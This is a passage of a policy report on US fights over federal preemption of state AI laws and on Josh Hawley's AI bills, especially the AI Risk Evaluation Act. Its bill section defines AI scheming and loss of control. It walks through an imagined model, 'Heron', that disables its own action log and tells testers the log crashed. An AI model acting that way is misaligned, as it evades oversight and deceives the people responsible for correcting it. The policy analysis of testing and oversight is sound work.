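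Bannon said Trump's advisers were attempting "an entirely unenforceable EO" after "two humiliating face plants on must-pass legislation", Raw Story reported. He blamed the "tech bros" rather than Trump for turning the president's base against him.

His claim that nobody could enforce the order had some legal support. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to ban state AI regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order.

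Still, an administration can stop a state law without winning in court. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason, but the order had more effect than Bannon suggested when he called it "unenforceable."

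Greene had already announced her resignation, in November 2025, after a break with Trump that RadarOnline's *Marjorie Taylor Greene Drags Trump Administration's 'Weird and Embarrassing' Social Media Post* (2026) attributes largely to his handling of the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. AI was a smaller disagreement between them. When she left the House in January 2026, the populists lost a member who had promised to vote against any bill that "lets AI run wild for the next 10 years". Since then she has backed the Humans First campaign against data centres.

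### Preemption in 2026

Bannon told viewers in January 2026 that the argument over AI was "by far the most vicious" he had seen in Washington, as Perrotta reported. The proposals that followed were more varied than the flat ban of 2025, and several offered federal rules in exchange for states giving up power.

| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| March 20 | White House legislative framework | Congress would write a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
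| June 4 | Draft bill from Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) | Three years of preemption |
| July 1 | Proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission | Laws like Colorado's 2024 act would give way where they conflict with federal regulation |
| July 23 | FRONTIER Act, also from Obernolte and Trahan | No new state duties on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
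| October 16 | Draft bill from the AI company Anthropic | Would override certain state laws, including some of California's |
| November 19 | Trahan's outline of a revised FRONTIER Act | Would override only laws weaker than the federal one |

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze. Fiefia still objected in December, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quoted him as saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Greene had made the same argument about the unknown against a ten-year freeze. A shorter freeze helps only if AI changes slowly enough for the shorter period to be safe.

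The FRONTIER Act applies only to developers who train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold intended to cover the most powerful systems. It would leave states free to protect children and to regulate businesses that deploy AI. It would therefore spare most of the laws that parents and governors defended in 2025, but block new state duties in the areas most relevant to frontier risk. Fiefia's defeated bill consisted largely of such duties.

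By December 2026 Congress had not passed an AI law preempting state laws. Trahan had released an outline of her changes but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, reported that Obernolte had not signed on and that Trahan might go ahead without him. With Democrats about to take over the House, the version most likely to pass was one that let states set stricter AI rules than the federal government.

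### The case for one national standard

The tech right's first argument is that state rules conflict. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, gave an example at a debate on December 1, 2026. Some states require online services to check users' ages, and some restrict collecting or storing the personal information that a service could use for the check. A company operating in both kinds of state has a real problem that neither legislature can solve alone. Schruers also worried that each state might define an AI product differently.

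Supporters of preemption often cite the number of state bills to show the scale of the problem. CCIA counted 1,134 in 2025, but legislatures enacted only 131, about one in nine. CCIA's chief economist also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that, $561 billion, is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, so it is better evidence of what the industry believes than of what preemption would do.

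Thierer, whose R Street Institute first proposed a moratorium, testified to Congress that a pause would give innovators "breathing space". He cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as a precedent for a federal moratorium that protects interstate commerce. Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, said at Greene's hearing that AI is inherently interstate commerce. This argument is stronger than the populists usually admit. A model developed in California reaches people in every state, so California's rules on how to build it affect Georgians, who can't vote in California.

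Greene replied that states would sort themselves out, with some regulating and others competing for investment. That works better for a data centre, which sits in one place, than for a model that every state uses. *Tech Neutrality Lets Big Tech Off the Hook*, a conservative essay in the Daily Signal, gave a better answer, arguing that states notice new harms first and can try out remedies long before Congress acts. The essay accepts that the country needs national standards, but rejects "a gag order on the states" in return for a promise of federal rules later.

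Trump and Johnson argued hardest that the US needed preemption to stay ahead of China. *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) quotes Trump as saying that without a single federal standard, China "will easily catch us in the AI race". Johnson said that Democratic states might stifle AI with regulation. He also said that part of the analysis was classified, which made his case hard for outsiders to check.

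Greene answered that competing with China "does not mean become like China", according to Benzinga's *Marjorie Taylor Greene raises deep concerns over environmental devastation*. Her reply leaves open what America should do if regulation does slow its companies down. Bannon addressed that in his September 2026 interview with NPR. He said that China's AI industry depends on American technology, so Washington could cut it off and then "take our time" building a regulator.

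If Bannon is right about that dependence, America no longer needs to hurry because of the race, but if he is wrong, China will carry on while America regulates. His plan would also take researchers away from American AI companies, because he wants to expel the Chinese nationals who work for them. A Carnegie Endowment study cited by NPR found that of 100 top Chinese researchers who were at American companies or universities in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions years later.

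Both sides claim to be defending small companies. The investor Marc Andreessen called a 50-state patchwork "a startup killer", and Schruers said that small firms might pull out of states where compliance costs too much. Bannon worries that the biggest laboratories will ask Washington for rules only they can afford. They can both be right, because complying costs a start-up proportionally more whoever writes the rules. But exempting small companies deals with much of the problem. Fiefia's bill put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, so "startup killer" poorly described the kind of state law most concerned with frontier risk.

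### Would they accept a strict federal law?

Suppose Congress offered a law that required developers to test their most powerful models before release, let a federal agency block dangerous ones, and cancelled every state law on the subject. Someone who opposed preemption because it would leave the companies unregulated could accept that law, but someone who believed states should govern themselves would object however strict the federal rules were.

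Bannon would probably accept federal preemption if he trusted the people writing the law. In May 2026 he and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed a letter asking the president to test and approve powerful AI models before release, as Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reported. By September he was suggesting a regulator like the Atomic Energy Commission. Washington, rather than the states, regulates the safety of nuclear reactors, so someone concerned mainly with state sovereignty would be unlikely to choose that model. Bannon seems to value state laws more as protection until a federal one exists. He would still resist a law that he thought the big laboratories had designed, and he told NPR that they might use regulation to shift their financial risk onto the public.

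Davis has come closer to accepting the trade outright. According to South Shore Press' *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs*, he said on *War Room* in December 2025 that the original goal had been "total amnesty", with no federal regulation at all, and he welcomed a shift towards preemption with enforceable safeguards. He was more favourable to that month's federal effort than Bannon was, though the two had fought the earlier versions together. Marsha Blackburn has gone further. In April 2026, in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, she promoted her own bill for a single national standard, built around protecting children from sexual abuse material and dangerous chatbots. She had fought preemption ten months earlier because there was no federal law behind it, and her bill was meant to supply one.

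Greene's reasons are harder to determine. When Johnson promised federal rules in June 2025, she replied that she hadn't read any such bill and wouldn't "destroy federalism" for a promise. That reply doesn't show how she would have voted on an actual bill, but her other statements strongly suggest she would have opposed one that overrode state laws. She promised to vote against *any* bill that took away states' right to protect jobs and families, and in November she said states had the right to regulate "AI and anything else". By her own account, states' rights were reason enough to oppose preemption. But she never had to choose between states' rights and a strict federal law, because she left Congress before that choice came to a vote.

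Even Fiefia, one of the firmest defenders of state power in this dispute, said at the December debate that Washington should handle catastrophic AI risks that cross state lines. He would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

Trahan's November outline would avoid forcing the choice through floor preemption, in which a federal law sets a minimum and states may add to it. Bannon could have his national regulator, and Greene's home state of Georgia could still pass a tougher law. But the companies would still have to follow each state's stricter rules, which they wanted preemption mainly to avoid.

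## What would the Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill do about loss of control?

On September 29, 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which would require developers of the most powerful models to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing them. The bill leaves state law alone, unlike most of the federal AI bills of 2026, which offered national rules in exchange for some of the states' power to write their own. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill addresses loss of control far more directly than anything senators said during the moratorium fight. Its testing programme could detect that a model deceives its developers, but nothing in the bill clearly lets the government keep that model off the market.

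### Which models, and which behaviour

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the FRONTIER Act later adopted. Computing power is much easier to measure than danger, but Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* pointed out that better training methods could produce a risky model below the threshold. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only through a joint resolution, which must pass both chambers and go to the president like any other law.

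The programme would collect data on how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". That term covers loss-of-control scenarios, scheming, weaponisation by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. An attempt at any of these also counts.

A "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of seven things:

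- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set;
- alters its operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
- operates beyond the scope they intended;
- pursues goals different from the ones they intended;
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- otherwise behaves so unpredictably that it harms humanity.

Only the last condition mentions harm, and none requires that people be unable to stop the system. A coding assistant that edits a file after its user told it not to would meet the first condition, even if the user could undo the edit in seconds. The definition is much broader than what researchers usually mean by losing control. This does little harm while the definition is only used to decide what testers count, but it would matter a great deal if a later law banned any model that showed a loss-of-control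 scenario, because every current chatbot sometimes ignores an instruction.

"Scheming behavior" is narrower than loss of control. It means an AI system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding its true capabilities and objectives or trying to subvert oversight or shutdown.

The bill's definition of "artificial superintelligence" has three parts, and a system must meet all of them or be easy to modify so that it does. Such a system can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad goals, match or exceed human performance across *most* domains, and potentially change itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control. Many people would call the first two parts human-level AI, since "superintelligence" usually refers to something well beyond us. The third part makes danger a condition, so a system far cleverer than any person would fall outside the definition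 if it could not modify itself.

### What a developer would have to do

Section 4 requires developers to participate in the programme and to give the Secretary, on request, any materials needed for it. These may include the model's code, training data, architecture details and weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves). Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

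A developer may not deploy its model unless it complies with these duties. Deploying means giving anyone outside the company access, whether by selling the model or by publishing it for free. A developer that violates either the duties or the ban faces a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The minimum fine comes to $365 million a year, so a company with annual revenue of $40 billion could withhold its weights for less than one percent of that revenue. Biometric Update wrote that even the largest companies would not treat the fine as a cost of doing business, but that is doubtful at the minimum rate. The bill sets no maximum, so the deterrent would depend on how far above the minimum a court was willing to go.

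The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up the programme. Its testers would have to use attacks at least as strong as the jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) they expect in the real world. Where feasible, the department would also arrange independent assessments, including blind ones. It would then give each developer a formal report on the risks it found, and recommend ways to contain them.

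The department has some relevant experience, since it runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers and does a lot of classified research. But Patrick Coyle, who writes about security legislation, noted in *Review* (2025) that the bill gives it no new money. He also found nothing to stop the department from sharing what it collects, either on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act. That act's exemptions for trade secrets and classified records should cover model weights. Theft is probably the bigger worry, because the programme could gather the weights of every leading American model in one department, and the bill has no section on guarding them.

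### One model goes through the programme

Suppose the bill becomes law, and a company trains a model called Heron using 3 × 10^26 operations. The company doesn't have to tell anyone. An official at the Department of Energy reads about Heron in the trade press and requests its weights, code and training data, and the company sends them.

The department's testers give Heron 200 long office tasks. In six of them, it switches off the log that records its actions, then tells the tester that the log crashed. Under the bill's definitions, this is a loss-of-control scenario because Heron subverted an oversight mechanism. It is also scheming because Heron lied about it. The department sends the company a report describing the six runs and recommending that Heron be kept away from systems that can edit their own logs.

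The company reads the report, decides that six runs in 200 is tolerable, and releases Heron the next morning. On the most natural reading of the bill, this is legal, because the company took part and handed over everything the department requested, and the bill sets no score that a model must reach. The Secretary can describe Heron in the next annual report to Congress and leave any action to Congress.

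If the company had withheld the weights and released Heron anyway, the fines would have started that day. If it had used Heron only internally, to design its successor, Heron would not have counted as "deployed", even if it kept switching off logs.

A stricter Secretary might be able to stop the release, because the bill doesn't define "participate". The department could claim that a company participates only once testing is complete, or only if it adopts the recommended precautions. It could also keep requesting more material. The bill sets no deadline for finishing a test, so a slow or hostile department could hold up a model for months without formally refusing it. A court might eventually rule against the department, but the company may not be able to wait that long to launch its product.

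This gap explains why descriptions of the bill differ so much. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a model would have to meet "required safety criteria" and that developers would need "government clearance". The bill's text contains neither. Coyle concluded that the bill gives the department no power to regulate developers, but that compulsory disclosure backed by fines makes it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into a real one.

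A later House bill included an explicit approval power. Introduced in November 2026 by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, it would have the National Security Agency review powerful models for 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Under this bill, Heron's developer would have had to do something about the log. But the reviewers would be checking whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, so they might never have run the test that exposed Heron.

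### Nationalisation and the permanent plan

Critics focus on a clause in Section 5 that directs the programme to develop "proposed options" for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to prevent or manage superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise". The department would only write up the options, and Congress would have to pass another law to use any of them, including nationalisation. Still, nationalisation is the only drastic measure the clause names, which is surprising in a bill with a Republican lead sponsor.

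The department would also have to give Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment. In it, the department would analyse the test results, including any signs of self-replication, scheming and AI systems that automate AI development. It would also recommend standards, certification and licensing, outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing continuously, and suggest whether the country needs a new agency. If the department took its full 90 days to start the programme, it would have to base the plan on only nine months of testing. It would update the plan every year until the programme ended, which would happen seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

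The bill mostly postpones the hard decisions. It would give Congress proposals and information about dangerous models, and leave a later Congress to decide whether to forbid anything.

### From the 2023 framework to the bill

In September 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal published a one-page framework for AI legislation that was tougher than their later Risk Evaluation Act. Blumenthal then chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on technology, and Hawley was its senior Republican. The framework, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), called for an independent body to license developers, who would have to test their models before release and report serious incidents to keep their licences. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The Risk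 Evaluation Act came two years later and differs from the framework in most respects.

| | 2023 framework | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition | Models that took more than 10^26 operations to train |
| Overseer | A new independent body | The Department of Energy |
| Condition for developers | A licence, which depends on testing, risk management and incident reporting | Taking part in the programme and handing over materials on request |
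| Lawsuits by victims | Yes | No |
| Special protection for children | Yes | No |
| Effects on jobs | The overseer monitors them | Testers assess the risk to labour markets |
| Loss of control and superintelligence | Not mentioned | Defined, and a main subject of testing |

The bill is weaker than the framework on enforcement, but its subject is much closer to what AI safety researchers worry about. It also drops a useful requirement: it defines an adverse incident but doesn't make developers report one. If Heron passed every test and started deleting logs a month after its release, its maker wouldn't have to tell the department unless asked. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted in Biometric Update, thinks testing before release is "not enough" for this reason, and wants companies to report what goes wrong afterwards.

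The senators had already heard about loss of control before the change of subject. In July 2023, six weeks before they published the framework, which didn't mention it, they held a hearing with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, remarked that the discussion had focused "a surprising amount" on existential risk. *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), from the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for AI regulation, praised the senators for taking the subject seriously.

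Hawley focused on other issues that day, at least according to his office's summary. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes him questioning the witnesses about Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains, and jobs moving overseas. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), lists a newspaper article he submitted about the toll on the workers who clean up ChatGPT's output.

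The subcommittee continued to hear from former laboratory insiders, including William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI, and Helen Toner, who had served on its board, in September 2024 (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). Witnesses like these may have persuaded the senators to write loss of control into a bill, but the only evidence for this is that the testimony came first.

### What the sponsors emphasised

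Hawley presented the bill to the public as a check on the industry. In his office's announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), he begins with "Big Tech companies" whose risks grow "unchecked and underreported", and urges Congress not to put AI ahead of national security, civil liberties and labour protections. Blumenthal lists infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties. Neither senator mentions loss of control, scheming or superintelligence in his statement.

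The senators were open about those parts of the bill. A memo they shared with reporters gave "loss-of-control scenarios and weaponization by adversaries" as its examples of adverse incidents, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*. Americans for Responsible Innovation named the same two risks in its endorsement, MacKenzie reported in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. These descriptions reached the people most likely to read the bill. Hawley evidently didn't expect loss of control to be its main selling point in Missouri, because he talked to voters about Big Tech and their jobs. Most politicians choose their emphasis this way, and everything he listed is in the bill.

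The bill's text may not reveal much about what Hawley believes, because he may well not have written it. It uses many specialist terms from AI safety and security research, such as "scheming", "red teams" and "blind model evaluations", which a reader who knew only his speeches wouldn't expect from him. Senators usually rely on their staff and the Senate's legislative lawyers to write bills, and advocacy groups often send in suggestions. The bill doesn't record who contributed which passage. Safety groups praised it when it came out, but that doesn't show whether they helped write it, because they would have praised it either way.

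The bill's wording is still fair evidence that Hawley thinks loss of control is possible and worth checking for, though it doesn't show that this was his main reason for acting. He put his name first on a bill that twice mentions existential dangers to humanity, at a time when the White House was trying to remove obstacles to AI development. If he thought the idea was ridiculous, he could have had his staff take those lines out.

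A year later, Hawley described his own view in almost those terms. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported that he said at a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, that he did not know whether AI was an existential threat. That uncertainty is a good reason to want a testing programme, but by then he was more interested in making companies pay for the damage their products cause.

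### Praise from MIRI, objections from *Reason*

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence everywhere. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a member of its governance team called the bill "an exciting step" and praised it for requiring disclosure before deployment and for focusing on the failures most likely to end in catastrophe. The writer even liked the nationalisation clause, as a sign that the sponsors take superintelligence seriously.

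The post describes developers as disclosing essentially everything about a model before release, but the bill requires them to hand over only what the department requests. A department with no extra staff, or with a Secretary who disliked the programme, might request very little. The post concedes that the bill would not by itself prevent anyone from building superintelligence too early, and describes the bill's main value as the expertise and institutions it would create.

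The post also identifies two gaps. First, the bill does nothing about superintelligence built in other countries. The post suggests adding a sentence that would require the bill's plan for permanent oversight to cover a treaty. A defender could reply that no domestic testing programme can address foreign development, and that the plan could already recommend a treaty, but nothing in the bill requires the plan to cover one.

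The second gap is more serious, because the bill doesn't require companies to disclose anything before they start training a model or using it internally. A model could escape, or sabotage its makers' research, without ever going on sale. The bill's definition of a covered developer does include someone who takes steps to start a training run, so the Secretary could argue that the duty to provide information begins then. But a company could answer that the bill covers only a system that "was trained" with enough computing power, which isn't true of one still in training. The department would also need to know that a model exists before it could request information about it.

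The libertarian magazine *Reason* attacked the bill from the other side. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* said the bill required federal "testing and approval" and quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who called it a "federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The bill contains no approval step, as Heron's release showed. Ball's phrase is easier to defend, because the bill sets no deadline and doesn't define the duty to participate, and these gaps could together work as a veto. Supporters could answer much of this objection by adding a time limit like the one in Gottheimer's bill.

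*Reason* found the nationalisation clause ominous. The department would only be writing up an option for Congress, but if it spent years preparing a plan to take over the industry, a later government could more easily do so in a panic. Someone who expects superintelligence would see that preparation as a benefit.

The magazine also argued that Hawley overrates the danger to jobs. Even if that's right, it is a poor reason to reject the bill, because the programme is supposed to gather evidence on that question. The tests for scheming and sabotage would be just as useful if AI replaced no workers.

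*Reason*'s last objection is that America would lose its lead in AI because of the time and money spent on compliance. The ban covers anyone who deploys a large model in American commerce, including a Chinese company, so the same rules would apply to everyone inside the United States, at least on paper. Abroad, a Chinese laboratory could release a model while its American competitor waited for test results. How much this matters depends on how long the wait is, which the bill doesn't specify and *Reason* doesn't estimate. MIRI's post agrees that the bill would impose costs on AI development and counts the precedent as one of the bill's strengths.

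### Still in committee

The Senate referred the bill to Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. In mid-2026, Legisletter's tracker page, *S. 2938*, still listed that referral as the latest action. Marsha Blackburn, a committee member, became a cosponsor in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her influence might get the bill a hearing there, but industry opposition could still stop it. Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking congressional leaders for a vote in September, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), and there is no sign that they had got one by December.

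Other proposals had overtaken the Risk Evaluation Act by late 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models outright and would override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk", even if the company uses it only internally. A November survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), discusses the FRONTIER Act and several other bills under frontier safety, but not the Risk Evaluation Act. The survey mentions Hawley for a newer bill on liability for hacking by AI agents.

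By November, the Risk Evaluation Act had spent nearly 14 months in Cruz's Commerce Committee. It will expire with the current Congress on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. Hawley and Blumenthal can reintroduce it after that, but Democrats will then control the committee. Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, has published her own framework, which would make developers promptly report any loss of control over an autonomous agent. Cruz told reporters in November that he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

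## What harms do Hawley's other AI bills address?

The Risk Evaluation Act is the only one of Josh Hawley's AI bills that is mainly about AI systems escaping their makers' control. The six others he put his name to between June 2023 and February 2026 deal with deepfakes, copied writing, teenage suicide, layoffs and electricity costs. Only two of those six would do much about a dangerous system whose maker had been honest, obeyed the law and taken sensible precautions.

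### Three ways to sue an AI company

Hawley's preferred remedy is to let people sue. His first AI bill with Richard Blumenthal, in June 2023, concerned Section 230, a 1996 law that generally stops people from suing an online service over what its users post. It is unclear whether the law also protects a company from claims over what its own AI writes or draws. The bill, U.S. Congress' *S. 1993* (2023), would have settled this by removing the protection against any civil claim or criminal charge involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. The main example in the announcement from Hawley's Senate office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), was the deepfake, a lifelike false image of a real person. But the bill created no new offence, so a victim would still have had to show that the company broke some other law, and a careful developer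 would have faced little legal risk from the bill.

At the end of 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, which seldom agree, both signed a letter saying the bill would threaten free expression and content moderation, according to Akin's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023). The wording was so broad that a social network could have lost its protection over a user's post because the user made the picture in it with the network's own image tool. The bill never became law.

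The *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act*, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in July 2025, would let people sue anyone who uses their personal data or copyrighted work without their express prior consent. Training a commercial AI model would count as use, and so would generating content that imitates someone's work. Authors could sue even if they had never registered their copyright. A successful plaintiff would receive their actual loss, three times the defendant's profits from the data, or $1,000, whichever is greatest. The court could add punitive damages, and companies couldn't force the dispute into private arbitration.

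The bill applies to "any person," not only to AI companies, so read literally it could cover a shop that keeps an old customer's address. It doesn't regulate how a model behaves, so a company that paid every author and got everyone's consent could train any model under the bill.

The third bill, the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), is the most relevant to dangerous systems. Dick Durbin, a Democratic senator from Illinois, introduced it with Hawley on the same day as the Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). It would treat AI systems as products, like cars or ladders. Developers would be liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken warranties, and strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview*. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove that the company was careless.

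The AI LEAD Act would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue, even over harm that happened before it became law, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. The law firm thought allowing suits over past harm might be unfair to companies, but it would presumably help parents whose children have already died. In their summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the sponsors blame companies that rush products to market, and their main example is chatbots that contributed to the deaths of several teenagers.

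Strict liability would give even a conscientious developer a reason to hold back a model it wasn't sure about. It works less well for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. If a runaway model did $2 trillion of damage and its developer was worth $100 billion, the victims would recover at most a twentieth of their losses. The developer would therefore have too little reason to guard against that disaster, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Nobody can sue over a near miss either, so the developer of Heron, the imaginary model that switched off its own logs, wouldn't face a claim until the model hurt someone.

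### Chatbots and children

The GUARD Act, which Hawley introduced in October 2025, would ban all companies, however responsible, from offering minors AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate friendship or romance. Chatbots would also have to tell users that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots had sexually explicit exchanges with minors or urged them to harm themselves, according to Hawley's Senate office in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

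The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22 to 0 in April 2026, after narrowing it. Roll Call reported that the original would have made it a crime to offer a chatbot that even posed a risk of sexual conversations with minors. That could have caught a company whose chatbot misbehaved despite the company's best efforts, the closest any of these six bills came to punishing a failure of control. The amended version punishes companies that knowingly provide a chatbot that has such conversations. It also limits age checks to companion chatbots, leaving out general ones.

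By May the bill had 19 cosponsors, six of them Republicans (U.S. Congress, *S. 3062*, 2025). None of Hawley's other AI bills has nearly as much support.

### Jobs and electricity

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Hawley introduced with Virginia Democrat Mark Warner in November 2025, would require large employers and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department how many jobs they cut because of AI, but it wouldn't limit those cuts. Employers would have to decide which layoffs AI had caused, and a company that bought new software after a bad quarter could honestly attribute its layoffs to either one.

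Hawley's electricity bill, the GRID Act, is stricter. Utilities normally spread the cost of new power plants across all their customers, so households can end up paying for plants that data centres need. The bill would require data centres that use at least 20 megawatts to supply their own power, and would give households priority when electricity was short, according to KBIA's *Sen. Josh Hawley wants data centers to build their own power plants* (2026). Operators would also have to publish their current and expected electricity use.

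Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Hawley wanted to write into law Trump's January promise that data centres wouldn't raise people's bills. In September 2026, according to VoteWiser, he introduced another bill to stop technology companies from getting special tax breaks for building in low-income areas.

| Bill | Date | Main partner | Harm named | Remedy | Would it restrain a dangerous system from a well-behaved company? |
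|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | June 2023 | Blumenthal | Deepfakes and other harmful AI content | Removes a defence against lawsuits and charges | Hardly, since the company must have broken another law |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | July 2025 | Blumenthal | Use of creative work and personal data without consent | Right to sue | No |
| AI LEAD Act | September 2025 | Durbin (lead sponsor) | Unsafe design, especially chatbots linked to teenagers' deaths | Product liability | Yes, but only through the threat of paying for harm |
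| GUARD Act | October 2025 | Blumenthal | Sexual content, self-harm and emotional dependence among minors | Ban on companions for minors, criminal penalties | Yes, but only companion chatbots, and only for minors |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | November 2025 | Warner | Layoffs | Reports to the Labor Department | No |
| GRID Act | February 2026 | Blumenthal | Higher electricity bills | Data centres supply their own power | No |

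That is two of the six bills. Neither would require anyone to test a model for deception or escape before its release. Including the Risk Evaluation Act, which could at least detect those behaviours, makes it three of seven. Hawley's later AI Agent Accountability Act, on hacking by AI agents, comes closer to the subject than any of the six.

### The data-centre moratorium

On November 11, 2026, eight days after the midterm elections, Hawley posted a list of things Senate Republicans should do before losing their majority. The list, as quoted by Townhall, put a "MORATORIUM on data centers" between defunding Planned Parenthood and suspending the gas tax. Merino's (2026) article *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium* treated the call as part of this wider list, and Newsweek connected the call to the party's heavy losses.

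Townhall found Hawley's reasons unclear and suspected he was trying to repair the party's image. The timing supports that suspicion, but he had been moving towards a moratorium since the spring. When an interviewer asked him in March about a moratorium, he warned that residents would start refusing data centres without guarantees on electricity and water, but he didn't endorse one, according to St. Joseph Post's *Missouri U.S. Senator on data center moratorium* (2026). By June he was writing that companies "should be prohibited from building any further data complexes" until they agreed to supply their own power, protect household rates and safeguard local water.

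In between, the council in Festus, a Missouri town of about 12,000 people, approved a $6 billion data centre after hours of objections from residents. Soon afterwards, voters removed every council member who was up for re-election. Hawley has told this story repeatedly. He probably did have elections in mind, but he had already seen, months before the midterms, that approving a data centre could lose politicians their seats.

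A national moratorium would slow frontier AI at careful and careless companies alike, because developers need data centres to train larger models. But Hawley's demands concern the data centres and the people who live near them, and the roughly 4,000 he says the country already has would keep running. The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that Hawley had identified a real problem but that a nationwide halt was a "blunt and economically costly response". Hasan suggests that making developers pay for the extra power they need would deal with electricity bills more cheaply. Hawley's own GRID Act already takes much the same approach, though neither would address the risk of uncontrollable models.

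### Hawley's own account of his motives

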